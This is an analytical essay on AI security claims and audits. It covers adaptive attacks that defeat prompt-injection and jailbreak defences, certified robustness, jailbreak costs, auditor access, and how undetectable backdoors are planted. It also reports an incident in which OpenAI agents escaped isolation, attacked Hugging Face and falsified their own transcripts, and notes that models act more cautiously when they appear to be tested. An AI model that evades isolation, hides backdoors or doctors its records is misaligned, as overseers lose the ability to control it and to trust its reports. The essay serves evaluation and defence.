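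The critic's figure is the share of test cases in which somebody succeeded, and it rises with the number of tries. In one set-up with GPT-5 Mini, 0.2 per cent of submissions worked. At that rate, 1,000 independent submissions would have an 86 per cent chance of at least one success. A rate per test case means little unless the vendor also reports how many attempts each case received. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou describes a similar gap in another public competition, where participants caused one violation in every 25 chats but broke all the agents.

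The rate per test case is more useful when one determined attacker could turn the product against its owner, while the rate per attempt is more useful to a company that can detect failed attempts and suspend the account responsible after the first few.

### Why fixed attack sets overstate strength

Many developers test a defence with attacks that someone else collected earlier. Those attacks worked against an older model, and the developer may have trained the defence on similar ones. A real attacker whose first attempt fails will try something else.

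Testing with a fixed set of attacks can make a useless defence look effective. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a company could have added a useless filter to the model, run that attack and truthfully reported an attack success rate of zero. But when Nasr and colleagues used a program that revised its attacks after each failure, the program hijacked the undefended model in 75 per cent of cases.

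An attacker can fool an image classifier by changing an image's pixels so slightly that a person would not notice. Attackers find these changes by calculating how each pixel affects the classifier's answer. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference. Seven relied on disrupting this calculation, which stopped the usual attacks, but the classifier could still be fooled. They adapted their attacks and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

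Developers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke 13 published defences even though the designers had attempted such tests. Designers have usually repaired the weaknesses they thought of, so any that remain are likely to be ones their own attacks miss.

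### Twelve defences, tested again

Nasr and colleagues argued in October 2025 that researchers working on language models had forgotten these lessons. They tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, choosing a suitable adaptive attack for each. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. As in cryptography, the tests assumed an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power.

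Seven of the defences could be added to different models. The table shows how often each one failed in a sample of 80 AgentDojo cases, with the automated attacker allowed up to 800 tries per case. It also shows the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completed.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Fixed attack succeeded (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Adaptive attack succeeded (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Adaptive attack succeeded (GPT-5 Mini) |
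|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

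The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent, but the new attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Attacks succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO, which adds a protective instruction to the prompt, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which also rely on training. Data Sentinel, a detector that checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word, was reported to miss almost nothing, but the researchers bypassed it every time.

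PIGuard was the most effective defence with Gemini, but the agent then completed barely half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. PIGuard also did not delay successful attacks for long. When the automated attacker succeeded, it typically needed 46 tries against PIGuard, compared with 13 with no defence.

At least one human tester succeeded in each of the 29 set-ups that both people and the program attacked, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent. The comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people made separate attempts and the program had a single run at each set-up. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the program. A vendor that tests its product only with automated attacks will miss some attacks that people can find.

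The experiment refuted the claims of near-zero attack success, but it didn't show that the defences were worthless. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not what resources that would take, and they gave the program information that a real attacker might not have, such as a filter's confidence score. They accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. They also write that prompt-based defences added no robustness, which is hard to reconcile with their own result for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from 75 to 47 per cent. They expect a larger budget to raise the rate for that model too.

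### Replications and exceptions

Later work mostly supports these findings. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) treats adaptive testing as necessary for any credible claim and notes that another team, Schwinn and Geisler, also broke Circuit Breakers 100 per cent of the time. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an adaptive program made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defences meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed.

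The defence that held was ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it, and nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. This method works much better for protecting specific secrets, which a programmer can list in the code, than for blocking harmful answers about chemistry, which nobody can list in full.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) discusses another possible exception, Progent, which works outside the model to enforce rules about which tools an agent may use. Its designers report that their own adaptive attacks succeeded between 0.5 and 4.2 per cent of the time. Those results are weak evidence, given what happened to the image defences in 2020, but a rule enforced by code is also harder to manipulate with text than a model is. LaunchSafe Research, which set out to retest Progent with a small open model, points out that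 an attack can succeed only if the agent is able to do what the attacker wants, so an incompetent agent can look secure.

Commercial products show the same contrast between fixed and adaptive tests. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Auto Mode, a setting in its programming assistant Claude Code that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and measured an attack success rate of 0.00 per cent. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which succeeded about 60 to 80 per cent of the time in a small sample. The firm's 720 runs covered only 72 different situations, which did not include Rehberger's attack.

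Governments have begun to take part in larger tests. Staff from several AI companies and from the British and American government institutes that test AI helped analyse a public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents without the user noticing (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In total, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*), and every model failed at least once.

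### A claim that comes with a proof

All these results are measurements, and a better attacker could overturn any of them. For image classifiers, however, researchers can prove limited strength claims. The best-known method is randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues applied to large classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

1. The tester makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
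2. The classifier labels every copy, and the system returns the most common label.
3. From the votes, the tester calculates p, a cautious estimate of the probability that a noisy copy gets that label.

The label then cannot change if the attacker alters the image by less than the certified radius, R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area under the curve below it. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the image's colour values.

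The formula comes from the worst case, in which an attacker who moves the image by a distance d lowers the winning label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). The label is safe while this probability stays above one half, which is true when d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) explains that this two-class bound treats all the other labels as one label with probability 1 − p, which simplifies the calculation and can only make the radius smaller.

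If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then R is about 1.16, since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. If an attacker moved the image by a distance of 1, the winning label would still have a probability of at least about 63 per cent.

A radius of 1.16 is small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, a distance of √3 or about 1.73, so the guarantee does not cover it. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels alters each value by 0.003, less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

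More noise allows a larger radius but makes the classifier less accurate. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) varied the noise level σ from 0.12 to 3.00 on a standard set of small images. The average radius for correctly labelled images rose from 0.34 to 1.80, but the classifier labelled fewer images correctly. Testers estimate p from a finite number of copies, so the radius cannot exceed about 4σ in practice, and there is a small chance that the estimate is too high and the guarantee is false.

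The certificate covers one image at a time and guarantees only that the label will stay the same, even if that label is wrong. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that the usual form covers only changes up to a set distance, the same in every direction, though researchers have extended it to regions of other shapes. This approach does not work for reworded requests, because two sentences can ask for the same dangerous recipe with hardly a word in common, so they are not close together numerically.

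Proofs for language models are narrower still. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a filter that deletes parts of a request and checks what remains. If the filter detects a harmful request on its own, it will also detect that request with extra text attached, up to a set length. The guarantee does not cover reworded requests. Buyers should also check what a theorem covers. The MELON paper's title describes its method as a "provable defense", but Nasr and colleagues defeated it 95 per cent of the time on one model once their program had information about how it worked.

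For agents, the most promising guarantees come from the software around the model. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich published CaMeL, which plans an agent's steps before the agent reads any outside text, so instructions hidden in that text cannot add a step. Nasr and colleagues excluded such designs from their experiment because the attacks were certain to fail in most of the chosen cases. They also note that these designs suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read an email before deciding what to do next.

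### Hours and dollars

When a model's robustness cannot be proven, testers can measure how much work an attack takes. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute record how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get the first model to answer requests about biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get the second to do so.

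The institute's experts jailbroke both models, as they had every other system they had tested. The first took little time because a suitable jailbreak was already public, whereas the second required a new one. The hours needed to find a jailbreak therefore show how much work the first attacker must do, but overstate the work for anyone who copies it.

Two models tested by one team cannot establish a trend for the industry. The institute found much less progress at some companies, on subjects other than biology, and in models with public weights. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. The institute thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters most.

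The research organisation FAR.AI estimates the cost of an attack in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes its attacks on four leading models under identical conditions in July 2026. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold. At the $125 an hour that Schneier used in 1998, the institute's seven hours would cost about $900. The best safeguards may have improved a great deal since the institute's test, but the two organisations used different methods and tested different models. Like an unclaimed bounty, the $14,000 figure shows only that these particular attackers had not succeeded by that point.

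### Which system-card figures can be compared

Most buyers get their robustness figures from a system card, where a developer describes its tests of a new model. The table groups some results from 2026 by test. All are attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Results | Test | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5: 2.0%; Mythos 5: 2.6%; Opus 4.8: 5.5%; Muse Spark: 16.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0%; GPT-5.5: 20.8% | Indirect injection benchmark in Anthropic's July card, 15 attempts | With one another |
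| Claude Opus 5: 0% | Anthropic's own set of 129 browser scenarios | With other models on the same scenarios and with the same safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6: 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards | Control of a graphical screen, 200 attempts | With each other, to see what the safeguards add |
| GPT-6 Sol: 2.87% | OpenAI's indirect injection test | With other models on the same test |
| Gemini 4 Argon: 2.3%; Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64.7%; Nemotron 3.5 Super VL: 94.3% | Gray Swan's tracker, 15 attacks | With one another |

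The figures in the first row come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes the card. They allow the best comparison between companies because every model faced the same benchmark and the same number of attempts. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes. Anthropic may therefore have understood better than its rivals what kind of attack to prepare for. The benchmark is also a fixed set of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, though it is much harder than most.

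The new benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly. Opus 5's 0.2 per cent for a single attempt can be compared with Opus 4.8's 0.5 per cent, because both models were tested on the new benchmark. The 4.7 per cent reported for Opus 4.5 came from the older one, so it does not show that Opus 5 is more than 20 times as robust.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This result needs more caution. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 2.3 per cent on the true success rate. Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat found that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but one attempt in six succeeded when the model controlled a graphical screen. A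 vendor that published only the coding result could have claimed perfect robustness.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that the company ran most of the tests itself, with safeguards on unless otherwise noted. Other developers publish different information. VentureBeat compared four of them in spring 2026 and found that OpenAI used an internal test for GPT-5.5, while Google split its safety information between a model card and a separate report.

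Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, puts models from many companies through the same tests. Its prompt-injection results, reported by iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, range from 2.3 to 94.3 per cent. Argon's 2.3 per cent can be fairly compared with the 2.0 per cent in Anthropic's card for Opus 5 only if the scenarios, attacks and safeguards were the same. Both tests allowed 15 attacks. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with Nvidia, whose Nemotron model had the worst prompt-injection result.

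## What outsiders need to see to check an AI developer's claims

Cryptographers who attacked the AES candidates had the full specification and the source code. Most outsiders who test a leading AI model can only send it requests and read its replies. That may be enough to show that a safeguard fails, but not to check the developer's claims about what the model could do without its safeguards or how carefully its own staff tested it.

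### Does Kerckhoffs's principle apply to AI?

An AI model has no small secret part, like a cipher's key, that its developer could keep private, and quickly replace if it leaked, while publishing the rest. Training adjusts billions of weights together, and a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests depends on many of the same weights as its ability to answer harmless ones. The filters that companies use alongside their models are often neural networks with the same problem.

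If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer gains little by changing its own version, because the stolen copy still works. A leaked filter does less damage when the developer runs the service on its own servers, because it can train a new filter to replace the old one. This takes much longer than choosing a new key, though, and the new filter may have the same weaknesses if the developer trains it the same way.

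Kerckhoffs's principle is still a useful standard for testing. A safeguard meets it if it holds against an attacker who knows how it works. Nasr and colleagues assumed such an attacker when they tested 12 defences, and most failed. If a company also relies on secrecy, its customers should know that their protection could weaken if the details leak or a former employee discloses them.

### Open weights as public review

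Publishing a model's weights is the closest an AI company can come to open design. Anyone can then test the model without an account that the company could suspend. A downloaded copy doesn't change, so a second team can repeat a test exactly.

Researchers can also use open models to study closed ones, and criminals can use them to practise attacks. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers used an open model to develop some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

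The main argument against open weights is that anyone can remove the safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. In 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues did this to Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

A developer also cannot recall weights once people have copied them. Users of a broken cipher have good reason to switch to another, but people who downloaded a model to misuse it have no reason to give it up. NIST could publish the AES candidates and let outsiders attack them before anyone relied on them, whereas releasing a model's weights immediately exposes the public to any dangers reviewers later find.

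The maker of an open model therefore needs to make a claim about how much the model would help a criminal who retrained it. A claim that the model refuses dangerous requests is of little use, because retraining can remove the refusals. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and tested that version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, reports that outside experts reviewed OpenAI's safety work.

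Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute did this with small models, which then resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on texts about biological threats. But the models could still use dangerous information included in a request.

### Publishing the safeguards without the weights

A company can withhold its weights but publish the design of its safeguards, its threat model and its test results, including the failures. Anthropic did much of this for its Constitutional Classifiers. A researcher can use such a description to build a similar filter around an open model and look for weaknesses without asking permission. A buyer can check whether the threat model includes the attackers they worry about. Few companies publish this much. Brundage and colleagues found that neither developers nor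 outside evaluators typically publish substantive threat models.

This compromise has the same gap as the TETRA radio standard, where TEA1's weakness was in the part that ETSI withheld. A reader cannot tell from a description of an AI filter whether the company built it as described or applies it to all its traffic. To check that, an outsider needs access the public does not have.

### Four levels of access

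The table shows what outsiders can check with each kind of access. One kind cannot replace another; for example, someone who has only the weights cannot tell whether the company's filter is switched on.

| Access | Claims it can refute | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public queries | The service always refuses a certain kind of request | Particular attacks usually fail against the service that customers use |
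| Queries with the filters off | The model refuses such requests even without filters | The filters provide a certain share of the protection |
| Weights and internals | The model lacks a dangerous ability, if brief retraining brings it out | The ability is absent or hard to restore |
| Documents and staff | The company ran certain tests or followed its own rules | The tests took place as described, and the company did not publish only the favourable ones |

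Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers must guess which ones matter and can easily miss a rare failure or a backdoor. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without correcting the underlying fault. Testers also cannot study the system's parts separately, for example to find out whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it.

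A tester who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure. The tester can also change the signals inside the network directly, which may expose faults that are hard to trigger with words. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities the model has learned but normally does not show. Casper and colleagues add that documents and training data help auditors trace a fault to its source. For instance, researchers searched some widely used training datasets and found images of child abuse that others had overlooked.

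White-box access may also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to flatter a user's politics. A black-box tester can only look for examples of this, while a white-box tester can train a simple program to predict from the model's internal signals whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program fails, the model is less likely to be adapting its answers to the user's politics. But a better program might succeed, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

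The case for white-box access is weaker for jailbreaks in ordinary language. Its proponents concede that some black-box attacks on language models work as well as white-box ones. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which people without access to the weights beat every challenge.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides evidence about the particular system being audited and carries fewer risks than deeper access. But its claim that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice is too strong, because providers can change a model after a test and models can recognise tests. Models may also behave differently depending on who seems to be testing them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which the research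 lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company.

### Security objections and how to meet them

Developers worry that deeper access could leak their weights or trade secrets, and a leak could also harm the public if criminals got a dangerous model. According to Casper and colleagues, Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. The Huawei inspections give Google's claim some support, because the inspectors could not match the source code they read to the software in use. Inspecting a model's weights would have less of this problem, because the weights are what the company runs.

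Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis on the developer's servers without letting them copy the model's weights. The system would need careful design because some outputs that look harmless would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. For unrestricted access, they could work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

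Confidentiality agreements could add legal penalties for leaks, as they do for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. Enclaves and attestation could protect both the weights and the auditor's questions, but Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried this only on small systems not in commercial use.

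In practice, outside evaluators had far less access than these methods would allow. Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most of them had the same access as ordinary users. A few government institutes had seen internal documents or the reasoning that models write before they answer, but access to internals remained rare. Most assessments covered one model at one point in time, and companies often updated their systems without inviting the evaluators back. Some system cards did not name the evaluators.

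### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI allowed METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its analysis.

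The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part and whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or what the company planned to do next. The table compares the access METR had with the access it thinks a thorough investigation needs, as reported by The Decoder.

| What METR thinks investigators need | What it had in August 2026 |
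|---|---|
| To run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents, but not the research model behind the rest |
| Complete transcripts | About 30 per cent of the relevant activity at first, just over 90 per cent by the end |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| To search the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because the behaviour's origins in training were out of scope |

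A transcript records one agent's actions and reasoning. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators checked this selection against the agents' messages to one another. They took a random sample of messages, found 15 about Hugging Face, and could match only three of those to agents in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

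OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search much like one METR had proposed. The investigators already had some of these transcripts. This time they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them. Given the sample size, the true share of traceable messages could plausibly be from about 86 to 97 per cent.

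The fuller data changed the findings. On the third visit, the investigators learned that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts in about 7 per cent of cases, always on a small scale. METR does not suggest that OpenAI withheld anything to mislead it. But the investigators needed a second set of records to measure how much was missing from the first selection.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. They could not rule out that it had lied about what it found, particularly since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The period from 13 to 19 July, when agents broke into OpenAI's own systems, was out of scope, so METR also could not check whether the agents had altered records during that time.

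OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed at most thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that it worried the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its findings, but a company that can choose whether to invite an investigator has some influence over the report even if it pays nothing.

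In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that the right to redact defeats the purpose. He also said that auditors need to talk to staff, because a million documents alone are no more useful than none. METR's nine conversations partly support this, since the investigators used them to learn how OpenAI had selected the data. But Chiodo fears that auditors who share an office with staff will befriend them and find it harder to criticise them.

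### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Even an auditor who has all the weights can miss some faults. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model with a backdoor. Anyone with the secret key can change a few details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, and get it approved. The company could sell this service to applicants.

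The first backdoor method that Goldwasser and colleagues describe works with any model. The company adds a component that reads part of each input as a digital signature and controls the output if the signature is valid. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the secret key can find an input on which the altered model and the original differ, so black-box testing won't reveal the backdoor. An auditor with white-box access might notice the added component, but still could not produce an input that triggers it.

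The second method withstands white-box access, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for certain simple networks. One such network classifies an input *x* by the sign of this sum:

Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ + *bᵢ*))

Each *gᵢ* is a list of random numbers, and ⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ means multiplying its entries by the matching entries of *x* and adding the results. The *bᵢ* are also random, and training sets only the *wᵢ*. A dishonest trainer can use the prescribed procedure and data and tamper only with the random numbers. The trainer chooses each *gᵢ* so that, for a secret list *k*, ⟨*gᵢ*, *k*⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. Because cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, which reverses the decision.

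If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient program can distinguish random numbers that a trainer has tampered with from truly random ones, even with access to the weights and training data. These problems are closely related to those behind the new encryption standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The customer can prevent the attack by supplying the random numbers or demanding proof of how the trainer generated them. Users of Dual EC DRBG needed a similar explanation of how its two fixed numbers were chosen. However, Goldwasser and colleagues say this protects only customers who prescribe the training method and rent computing power. Customers who rely on the trainer's expertise have no agreed method to check against.

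The result does not show that any commercial model has such a backdoor, or that one could be hidden this way in a large language model. Developers normally start with random weights and then train all of them, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not know whether the backdoor would survive that training. They call their construction a proof of concept. White-box access can still help against ordinary faults and cruder backdoors.

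*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a limit on poisoning, in which attackers plant examples in the training data. The result covers attackers who can influence training only through the labels on those examples. If training can teach a model the secret rule for what triggers the backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant the backdoor this way.

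Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was simple, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and an auditor who only suspects a backdoor will usually have none. Kaneko's result does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the randomness of training.

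A customer may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Further training is unreliable. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one that behaves identically but that the standard training method leaves unchanged. Randomized smoothing, which adds noise to inputs, works if the attacker's changes to those inputs are small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare larger changes.

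Shafi Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan presented a way in 2025 to remove backdoors without detecting them, for problems whose correct answers follow certain mathematical rules. If the rule is linear, for example, the correct answer for *x* is the answer for *x* + *r* minus the answer for *r*. The customer picks *r* at random, asks the model for both answers and subtracts. Each input looks random on its own, so an attacker who prepared *x* cannot control the result. The customer does not need access to the weights, but nobody knows a comparable rule for which requests a chatbot should refuse.

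### AI assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI assurance levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Their costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they may still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Replies from several versions of the model, with filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Any deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
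| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internals; samples of training records; safety decisions; staff from several departments | Sophisticated fraud; problems in areas they did not sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models' weights; training data; any document or employee; continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
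| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware; facilities, at short notice | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They counted METR's earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits at that level. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain business from such audits.

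METR's August investigation does not exactly match any of these levels. The investigators could interview researchers and examined more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. As AAL-2 would require, they tested whether the data was complete instead of relying on OpenAI's assurance. But they had six days on site, studied one incident, and could not examine the company's wider practices, which an AAL-2 audit would cover over several months.

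An AAL, like a Common Criteria level, describes the examination, not its result, so an AAL-4 audit could conclude that a company is dangerous. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit report list its assumptions, such as the model version and filter settings, and that its conclusions be withdrawn or downgraded when those change. Customers could then see whether the audit still applied to the service they were using.

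## Laws against false claims and laws requiring audits

An AI developer can refuse any audit that Brundage and colleagues recommend unless a contract or law requires it. Lawmakers can require such a check before a product is used or punish a seller afterwards for a false claim. American regulators have relied mainly on punishment, while the European Union has written more rules that require checks in advance.

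### The duty to hold evidence

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn ointment, it decided that a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim about a product before making it. Gathering evidence later does not excuse the company. A seller who writes that "tests prove" a claim must have those tests. How much evidence is enough depends on the type of claim, the harm a false one would cause, the cost of testing and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

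This rule is useful against strength claims, which are hard to disprove. The FTC can win without breaking the product if it shows that the seller lacked adequate evidence. Five cases show how it has treated claims about encryption and AI. All five companies settled, so no court tested the allegations.

Henry Schein Practice Solutions sold Dentrix G5, software that dentists use to keep patient records, and advertised that it encrypted them. In 2010 the supplier of the program's database had warned the company that the database used a proprietary algorithm that was weaker than AES and had not been tested by outsiders. In 2013 a public security alert described the method as weak obfuscation, and the supplier renamed it "Data Camouflage". Schein kept advertising encryption until January 2014. In 2016 it agreed to pay $250,000, notify its customers and stop misdescribing its encryption.

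Zoom told users that it protected video meetings with end-to-end, 256-bit encryption. End-to-end means that only the participants hold the keys, but Zoom held keys that could have let it access the meetings. Journalists at The Intercept exposed this in March 2020, and days later researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that the keys had 128 bits. The FTC's 2021 order required Zoom to run a security programme and to have an outside assessor, whom the FTC could approve or reject, review it every two years. The order included no fine. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, and one objected that it did nothing for the affected users.

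Unlike Schein and Zoom, which had information that contradicted their advertisements, Workado had evidence for a narrower claim than the one it made. It advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, but independent testers measured 53 per cent on general text, little better than chance. According to the FTC, the model had learned to classify only academic writing. The 2025 order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any accuracy claim and to email its customers about the settlement.

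IntelliVision said its face-recognition software was free of racial and gender bias, had been trained on millions of faces and could not be fooled by a photo or video. The FTC said the company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and lacked adequate evidence for its other two claims. Under an order from January 2025, IntelliVision must test its software properly before making such claims again.

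Evolv told schools that its AI scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. In October 2022, a scanner at a school in New York State missed a seven-inch knife, which a student then used to stab another student. Staff raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate rose to about 50 per cent. The BBC reported that the scanners had missed large knives in 42 per cent of 24 walk-throughs in a 2021 evaluation. The FTC's 2024 settlement banned Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but again imposed no fine.

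### Why false strength claims go unpunished

Investigators need a reason to ask for a seller's evidence, and customers of a weak product seldom give them one. A dentist, for example, has no reason to complain if nobody has stolen the office's records. In the Schein and Zoom cases, the public learned the truth only after outsiders examined the technology. Evolv's customers could see that the scanners flagged laptops, but they didn't know when the scanners missed a knife unless someone used it.

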